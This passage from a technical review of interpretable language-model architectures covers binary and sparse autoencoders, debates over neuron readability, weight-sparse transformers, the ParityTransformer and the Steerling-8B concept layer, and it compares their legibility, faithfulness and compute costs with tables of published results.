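| 1B, layer 9 | 4 | 6 | 2,389 | 3,370 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 8 | 11 | 2,540 | 3,882 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 30 | 40 | 1,900 | 3,963 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
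| 3B, layer 20 | 50 | 70 | 2,286 | 5,956 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Cho and colleagues report no significant difference in error, but the binary version's error is higher in every row. In all but the first layer, the binary version found many more features, with lower scores on average. They attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and note that the average rises when the low-scoring features are removed, though this would be true of any method. A less favorable reading is that the difficulty has spread from a few frequent features to thousands of rarer ones.

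Some of the extra features are probably pieces of graded quantities. A single bit can't represent a shade of colour, so a binary autoencoder has to divide the range among several features. Cho and colleagues tested a compromise in which groups of bits act as the digits of one number. With four bits per feature, which gives 16 levels, the error in layer 11 fell by 40%, from 11.0 to 6.6. The number of interpretable features fell from 3,882 to 2,029, while the mean score rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. At least in that layer, making the features slightly less discrete would give a reader fewer of them to interpret and a more faithful account of the model.

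The same method gives a rough estimate of how much information a layer holds. A state in Llama 3.2-1B consists of 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, but the binary features needed to reconstruct it carried fewer than 700 bits. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the true figure is higher. The estimate still suggests that a discrete layer would need far less capacity than the storage format implies. But Cho and colleagues measured reconstruction error, not the model's loss with the reconstruction patched in, and a small error can raise the loss a lot if it affects something the model relies on.

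### Codes with a way around them

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses a single code in place of a sum of features. Its VQ-VAE assigns each word's activations in layer 8 to one of 400 codes and is trained to predict the activations in layer 12 from the codes.

Fourteen people guessed whether the model had judged sentences from film reviews positive or negative, seeing only a word cloud for each sentence. The cloud showed the words that shared a code with the sentence's most influential word. They were right 78% of the time, against 54% with clouds from an older clustering method. The study covered only 19 sentences and did not include SAEs. A panel of language models compared the codes with SAEs and rated the codes barely higher, at 1.89 against 1.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

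In one model, removing the direction of the most relevant code from the representation of a film-review sentence also reduced a classifier's accuracy to 6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the removal had reversed the sentiment information rather than erased it. The method had the largest effect in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more than any other method.

But the network that predicts layer 12 also receives the original continuous activations, so information can bypass the codes. When the researchers blocked this bypass, the codes became more alike in eight of nine cases, and removing a code did less harm in seven. They take this as a reason to keep the bypass. However, it also makes discrete states harder to judge, because codes can look cleaner when they don't have to carry information that is hard to express.

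### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned whether models need translating at all. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Neurons in current language models can take positive or negative values, and he treats the two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

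Cammarata thinks much of what looks like polysemanticity is a neuron expanding from one feature to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He also reports retraining InceptionV1, an early image model, with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after retraining. Engineers had made those architectural changes to help deep layers learn, so in this case better training also made the neurons more legible. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

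The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It stud. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%. If loss falls as compute to the power of 0.05, that is equivalent to training with about 1.8 times less compute, a much smaller reduction than Bushnaq estimated for the SAEs of 2024. The remaining neurons keep their exact continuous values, so the result supports treating weak activations as off, but it doesn't show that strong ones can be treated as simply on.

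Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A similar test gave the imperfect "search" feature a perfect score. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

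Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons do instead of when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen without any training detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. It also reports that these neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

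### What the neuron results leave out

Critics soon objected to the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to read models mainly to predict their behaviour in untested situations, so an explanation that works on familiar documents proves little. The post suggests harder material, including patterns invented for the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation of the model's behaviour should give the reader more information than the prompt does. The objection to familiar text applies equally to SAEs and codebooks.

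inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Goodfire's test had left alone a shared block of neurons that runs on every token. With that block included, the same model needs 12% to 18% of its active neurons, depending on how one ranks them, instead of 7.8%. Ordinary dense models need more. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of them had a clear description, nobody could read that many for each word, so the work would have to go to other models or to some further summary.

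The study also found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to a narrow range of tokens partly because they receive only the tokens sent by the router, the component that decides which experts handle each token. In two models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the router depends less on the token itself.

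Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is greater, and thinks that having it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, a model can have readable neurons that receive their inputs through a tangled residual stream.

In several of these studies, a state looks more legible when a frequent feature or a continuous bypass can carry the rest of the information. The legible part can still be useful, but scores for individual features can't show how much of a model someone understands. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switch a neuron off, then put back the activations that a judge model predicts from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. Nobody seems to have run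 that test on a full set of binary features, including the ones that are on half the time.

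## Transformers trained to be sparse enough to read, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have trained several transformers in which most weights or activations are zero, so that people can trace what the remaining ones do. These models are sparse but mostly not discrete, because nonzero activations can take any value. They still give the clearest estimates yet of how much more compute or text a legible model needs, because their designers trained them from scratch and compared them with dense models of about the same loss. Researchers had measured binary networks just as carefully, but without trying to read them, and most codebook models began as ordinary trained models.

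*The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, a post from the team behind the first of these models, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity. With activation sparsity, each feature is active only occasionally. With circuit sparsity, most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity, which means setting most weights to zero, guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features. Someone who wants to know why a neuron fired then has, say, ten incoming weights to check instead of two thousand. The post adds that weight sparsity comes at a "terrible cost" in training.

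### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Gradients are still computed for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its next update is large enough. The model starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule makes the activations sparse too.

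To measure legibility, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm searches for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between them. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which typically means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

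At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a dense model has nearly every possible edge. But removing just the few nodes in a sparse model's circuit badly damaged the full network's performance on the task. Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, although Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

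### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as a single token, and later has to choose between the two matching closing tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) and the paper together describe four steps:

1. The opening token's vector records single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another.
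2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in layer 10 compares a query from the last token with a key from each earlier token. The query is always positive and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
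4. The head copies the second neuron's signal from the opening quote to the last token. A positive signal favours a double quote and a negative one favours a single quote.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few other connections, Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The one for counting nested brackets uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they could only partly explain the one for tracking a variable's type. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had picked these three because the tasks looked simple. Some nodes in the string circuit also have other meanings elsewhere in the training data.

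### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and checked whether the circuits reflect what the full model does. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as expected. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time, although there is no reason to expect the full model to do this task. The circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

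In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed whenever both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have used a different method. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

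Part of the problem is the normalisation step before the output, which had also caused trouble in SoLU models. When most nodes are removed, this step amplifies the remaining signals, so even a faint one can determine the answer. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The 16-fold figure is therefore better evidence that small circuits exist than that they show how the model works. The successful prediction that very long lists would confuse the bracket counter is stronger evidence that a circuit shows how the model works, because it held for the whole model.

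### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by studying single weights. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that identifies such tokens. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

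To test the function, they restore the weight only where the function applies and measure how much of the lost performance this recovers. The description passes if this recovers at least 75% of the loss and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, which rules out descriptions too broad to be informative. The table gives the share of non-zero MLP weights with a passing description. The last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

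| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which have the same architecture. Sparse training made single weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss had a reliable description.

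Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description. This figure may overstate how many weights can't be described, because the functions can use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". But even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have separate descriptions, some of them for numbers with one, two or three digits.

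### Turning nodes into switches

A circuit with few edges is easy to draw, but its nodes can still carry graded values. Gao and colleagues tested how much the circuits depend on graded values by replacing every node with a step function with two possible outputs. Activations below the midpoint between the two outputs become the lower one, and the rest become the higher one. The outputs differ from node to node and need not be 0 and 1. To choose their starting values, the researchers split each node's activations at a threshold and averaged each side. They then trained the circuit while gradually turning a smooth function into the hard step, much as transformer programs turn soft choices into discrete ones.

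Many tasks still worked after binarising, though the results were noisy. Where binarising failed, the nodes often had a clear meaning that wasn't binary. One node had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Other nodes were the steadily growing attention channels mentioned earlier.

Circuits were easier to binarise when the model had more non-zero weights, even though having fewer makes circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a well-connected model can spread a graded quantity over several on-or-off nodes, while a node with few connections has to carry more information through each of them. If so, a model with both few connections and on-or-off nodes would lose more performance than either restriction alone would suggest. The test doesn't measure that loss, because it binarised small circuits on narrow tasks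 and left out the rest of the model.

### Where the extra compute goes

Weight-sparse transformers need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones, because their training steps are less efficient and because chips perform their multiplications inefficiently. Gao and colleagues don't say how much each problem contributes.

During training, many neurons die, and the rule for choosing which weights to keep is an inefficient way to explore the possibilities. Training also has to start with a dense model and thin it out slowly, because this gives much better results. The optimiser keeps running averages of the gradient for every weight, including those set to zero, and discarding these averages to save memory made the models worse. Gao and colleagues regard these as solvable research problems.

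The hardware problem is partly permanent. The fast circuits on a graphics chip load weights in dense tiles of up to 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero and the non-zero weights are scattered at random, a tile of that size contains about 33 of them. Almost every tile has at least one non-zero weight, so the chip can rarely skip a tile. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) explains that without special hardware, the chip multiplies the zeros too.

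The chip's general-purpose circuits can skip zeros, and Gao and colleagues found them faster than its matrix circuits when fewer than 1% of weights are non-zero. On an H100, the general-purpose circuits do about a sixteenth as many operations per second. With a thousandth of the arithmetic to do, they could in principle finish up to 60 times sooner if fetching scattered numbers from memory took no time. Training would speed up much less. Each training step uses each weight matrix in three multiplications, which compute the output, pass the gradient back, and compute the gradient of the weights. The last must cover every weight, because any zero weight might become non-zero again. Even if the other two took no time, training would be at most three times faster, unless someone finds a fast way to guess which weights will become non-zero.

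Engineers have so far achieved modest speed-ups, though none of the following methods is meant for weights as sparse as one in 1,000:

- Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models in which over 99% of the feedforward activations are zero. Their custom code made the models only about 20% faster to run and 22% faster to train. One of the three multiplications in each feedforward block still has to run in full to find out which activations are zero.
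- Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, report the first method that beats dense multiplication on modern high-memory chips when about half the weights are zero.
- Some chips can skip zeros if at least two in every four consecutive weights are zero. This doubles the speed at best, and Gao and colleagues generally got less.
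- *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tests a layer with 5% non-zero weights. Scattered zeros made it slower than a dense layer, but custom code ran 1.5 times faster than dense when the weights came in blocks of 16 by 16, and 2.3 times faster with blocks of 64 by 64.

The block pattern would probably undo much of the gain in readability, since each neuron in a block connects to at least 16 neighbours. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to route each one separately, so it could never fit in as much arithmetic as a chip for dense models. Better engineering might considerably reduce the 100- to 1,000-fold factor, but most of the reduction would have to come from better training.

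### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, so they tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a pair of simple maps, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP block. One map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates them back. They also trained mixtures of the two models, in which one takes over from the other partway through the computation, to match the dense model's predictions.

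In one test, the sparse model had a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. The researchers changed it from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests covered only two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, but they suggest that a readable model could help explain a competitive one. Training the readable model would still take a lot of compute.

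*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes an approach that uses less compute: further training an already trained model so that each token attends to very few others. In models with up to seven billion parameters, about 0.4% of the attention connections were enough to keep the original pretraining loss. The circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The sparse connections make it much easier to see where information moves in a large model, but they don't make the information itself readable, because the vectors that carry it are still dense.

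### Eight active neurons per layer

Sparse activations seem to reduce performance less than sparse weights do. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each MLP block and how many could be active at once. Each block in their main model has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active for each token.

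The neurons were scored with an automated description test like those used on sparse autoencoders. The judge was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 60% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than extra width.

The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per block to reach the same loss, an eighth as many as the readable version. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a smaller figure, which compares two sparse models. By their fitted formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires only 2.3 times as many neurons. When they trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons, which directly shows the superposition that the extra width avoids.

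Most of the neurons in the eightfold width stay inactive, but the model still has to compute every neuron's activation to find the top eight. A design that could find them without checking every neuron would use much less compute.

### The ParityTransformer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built the ParityTransformer, which has a bottleneck in front of every MLP block. In the main version, the bottleneck represents the incoming vector with 48 features out of about 33,000 and passes on only their weighted sum. The bottleneck resembles a codebook layer, except that each feature has a continuous strength, so the state is sparse but not discrete.

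A learned dictionary of this size would store 2,048 numbers for each feature in every layer, increasing the largest model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. The ParityTransformer instead computes each feature's direction from the feature's number, so it stores no dictionary. It writes the number in binary, and each coordinate of the direction has a fixed rule that selects some of the bits. The coordinate is positive if an even number of the selected bits are 1, and negative otherwise. In a toy version with three bits, feature 5 is 101. A coordinate whose rule selects the first two bits is negative, because only one of them is 1. A coordinate whose rule selects the first and last bits is positive, because both are 1. Every coordinate has the same magnitude, 1/√*d*, where *d* is the width of the residual stream.

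The features need to be nearly perpendicular so that they don't interfere. At the suggestion of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers took their rules from the theory of error-correcting codes, and they prove that no two features have a cosine similarity of more than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d},$$

which is about 0.045 for a width of 2,048. The directions never change during training. The rest of the network learns to make use of them, and Mack and colleagues bet that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if the network can use only a few at a time.

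The bottleneck selects features in stages. It first keeps the 16 strongest channels of the residual stream, which takes almost no computation because their values are already available. Each channel has a fixed set of "children" among the computed features, and the bottleneck scores only the children of those 16 channels and keeps the 32 highest-scoring. A smaller version adds a third stage and considers 256 children per parent, so its second stage scores at most 4,096 features instead of about 32,000. The layer also adjusts each feature's score using its running average and spread. Without this, up to 90% of the features died during training.

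### Extra tokens and slower steps

Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense model of similar capability. It needs more tokens and more time per token, and the multiplier is the product of those two ratios. The figures in the last row are products of the published ratios.

| | 1.3 billion, two levels | 200 million, two levels | 200 million, three levels |
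| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, ParityTransformer | 2.808 | 3.158 | 3.133 |
| Loss, dense model | 2.828 | 3.135 | 3.135 |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens, dense model | 3.0 billion | 2.13 billion | 2.13 billion |
| Extra tokens | 6.7 times | 9.4 times | 9.4 times |
| Slower steps | 1.22 times | 1.47 times | 2.06 times |
| Product | 8.1 times | 13.8 times | 19 times |

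Nearly all of the multiplier comes from extra tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, each step takes only 22% longer. A bottleneck that stored its dictionary and scored every feature would have made each step 3.15 times slower, so the computed directions and staged selection remove most of that slowdown. The model needs more tokens because it learns less from each one. This could be because the bottleneck discards useful information or because it makes training harder, and the experiments don't separate the two.

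The upper end of the 8 to 14 range matches the two-level model with 200 million parameters, not the larger one. The multiplier may therefore fall as models grow, but the evidence covers only two model sizes, trained with different settings.

The multiplier also depends on the choice of dense run. Another dense run needed 6.82 billion tokens to get within 1% of the larger ParityTransformer's loss, which would reduce the multiplier to about 3.6. But the researchers had planned that run for 26 billion tokens and stopped it before the learning rate decayed, and loss usually drops noticeably during that decay. The run with 3.0 billion tokens finished its schedule, so it is the fairer comparison. The small dense model's run also stopped early, so the two right-hand multipliers are probably too low.

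Even the figure of 8.1 may be too low, because 3.0 billion tokens is only 2.3 per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is about 20. A smaller dense model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

### How readable the ParityTransformer is

For most of the legibility tests, Mack and colleagues used a variant of the larger model with two additional training objectives and a slightly higher loss of 2.842, and compared its features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on a dense model. The variant's features did slightly better at sparse probing, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 for a TopK autoencoder. They also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to fire in some cases because a more specific one fires instead. But they were harder to describe in words, scoring 0.796 on the automated test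 of descriptions, against 0.859 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.891 for another common type.

The ParityTransformer looked better than the autoencoder in tests that changed their features. In three well-studied tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation, flipping its answer took fewer edits. The count favours it, however, because one edit could replace a feature with another, while an autoencoder needed one edit to remove the old feature and a second to add the new one. Steering the ParityTransformer towards a topic also worked somewhat better and damaged its fluency less. The judge's best average topic scores were about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the autoencoder, out of a possible 2, so neither method had much effect.

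By these scores, someone who wants features with clear descriptions would do better with a sparse autoencoder, which leaves the model's capability unchanged. The ParityTransformer's main advantage is that its features are the ones the model uses. An MLP block receives only the list of 48 features and the vector's overall length, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained. This guarantee doesn't extend to the attention heads, which still receive the continuous residual stream. In early experiments, putting the bottleneck in front of attention gave a similar loss but features that were harder to interpret.

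## Language models that predict through named concepts, 2020 to 2026

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the features mean before the model learns them, whereas the readable models described so far learn their own features, which people then have to interpret. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on photographs of birds. One network scores 112 attributes that people had labelled, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second network predicts the species from those scores alone. If the first network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

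An ordinary network identified the correct species out of 200 about 82% of the time. The bottleneck model reached about 80% when Koh and colleagues trained its two parts together, and 76% when they trained them separately. In a second test, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck model made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary one.

Training the parts together may help partly because it lets the scores carry information that their names don't describe. A score is continuous, so the second network could learn that 0.71 for "red wings" means one species and 0.74 another. Researchers call this concept leakage. As with weak activations in neurons, strict yes-or-no values would allow much less of it.

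A list of attributes can describe most of what distinguishes birds, but no list covers everything that affects the next word of a text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of readable designs, explains that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard whatever the list leaves out. Later designs therefore add an unlabeled side channel. CB-LLM (2025) applied this hybrid design to language models and added training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel. The side channel restores capability, but the named concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

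### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

The largest such model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity and so has a commercial interest in showing that legibility does little harm to performance. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with about eight billion parameters. It starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order rather than from left to right.

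Training the model required text labelled with concepts, so the company built a labelling system called Atlas. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages with free-form descriptions. Atlas then grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics, such as academic and commercial publishing. Finally, a smaller network labelled the roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

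People shown only a concept's most typical words found a clearly recognisable idea 55% of the time. In a blind test on 34 concepts, they rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50. The labels on individual passages were weaker. An AI judge rated them 2.94 on average, where 3 meant the concept was moderately present.

The concept layer sits after the last transformer layer and splits its output vector *h* into three parts:

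$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, *k̂*, is the sum of the known concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by that concept's activation, which is between 0 and 1. The second part, *û*, is calculated in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains.

To choose a token, the model multiplies *h* by a vector *W* for each possible token, which gives that token a score called a logit. Since *h* is a sum, every logit is a sum too:

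$$h \cdot W = \hat{k} \cdot W + \hat{u} \cdot W + \varepsilon \cdot W.$$

Suppose *h* is (3, 1) and the token "oven" has the vector (1, 0.5), so its logit is 3.5. If *h* is the sum of (1.8, 0) from the known concepts, (0.8, 0.6) from the unknown concepts and a residual of (0.4, 0.4), these parts contribute 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 to the logit. The known and unknown contributions split further into one term for each concept. All the terms, including the residual's, sum exactly to the logit, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the vector it describes.

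The decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as what remains of *h* after subtracting the other two parts. The output layer therefore receives the same vector it would have received without a concept layer, so the bottleneck doesn't limit what the finished model can pass on. It affects the model through training, which rewards correct concept scores and randomly drops some of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

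Madsen and colleagues measured how much a real bottleneck hurts performance by removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Even this version could use all the unknown concepts, so a model restricted to named ones would presumably do worse. However, the vectors of the unknown concepts all lie in a 256-dimensional space to save memory, and some of the drop in performance may come from that compression.

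The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and, by the researchers' formula for counting compute, about 3% of the arithmetic per token. In the smallest model they trained, it made up 89% of the parameters. The share shrinks because, if the number of concepts is fixed, the concept layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. The company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and by the same formula, a million named ones would add about eight billion parameters to a model of Steerling-8B's width.

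### Which exponent the fixed offset refers to

To find out whether the cost grows with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept versions of two kinds of model, left-to-right and diffusion. They trained several sizes at each of four compute budgets, found the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b}.$$

A higher coefficient *a* would mean a constant compute multiplier, while a smaller exponent *b* would mean one that grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues summarise their result as a "small, fixed" offset and not a growing penalty, which sounds like a change in the coefficient. But the offset they report is in the exponents:

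| Model | Exponent *b* of the loss | Estimated floor | 90% interval for the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right, ordinary | 0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

The concept models' loss falls faster with compute than that of ordinary models, so the performance gap narrows as compute grows. Taken literally, the difference in exponents implies that the concept models gain about 2% on ordinary left-to-right models and about 4% on ordinary diffusion models with every tenfold increase in compute, and would eventually overtake both.

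Madsen and colleagues don't believe this, and they are probably right. The concept layer makes up most of the smallest concept models, which raises their loss and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Steerling-8B is further evidence, because its loss was 2.72, while a plain power law fitted to the small concept models predicted about 2.25. A formula with a floor on the loss came much closer, at 2.61, but its error of 0.11 is still about a sixth of the loss it predicted above the floor.

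The fits also cover a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's summary. The largest budget was 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models. The study spans three orders of magnitude only with Steerling-8B included, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. The estimated floors are too uncertain to show whether concept models have a higher floor than ordinary models.

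*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier post from the company, reported instead that the exponents of the ordinary and concept models were in the same range and that the concept layer mostly added a small constant penalty, which it called a "fixed tax". If that is right, the compute multiplier hardly changes with scale. But the post compared only three sizes of each kind of model, and it described a concept layer without a residual, the version that later did so badly at 1.5 billion parameters. It isn't clear why the two results differ.

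Neither study found a performance penalty that grows with scale. But the penalty could still be large, and the exponents alone don't give a compute multiplier to compare with the 8 to 14 times estimated for the ParityTransformer. The ParityTransformer also has a real bottleneck, while Steerling's residual can carry any information past the named concepts.

### Steerling-8B against ordinary models

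Madsen and colleagues compare the finished model, Steerling-8B, with six open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven tests, and the others average 57.8%. Its average is about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the 10% in the report. The last two columns of the table separate the two mathematics tests from the five tests of other skills, mainly common sense and general knowledge.

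| Model | All seven tests | Five other tests | Two mathematics tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 61.8% | 26.2% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 64.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 64.3% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 71.1% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 70.4% | 35.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 66.1% | 50.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 76.9% | 43.3% |

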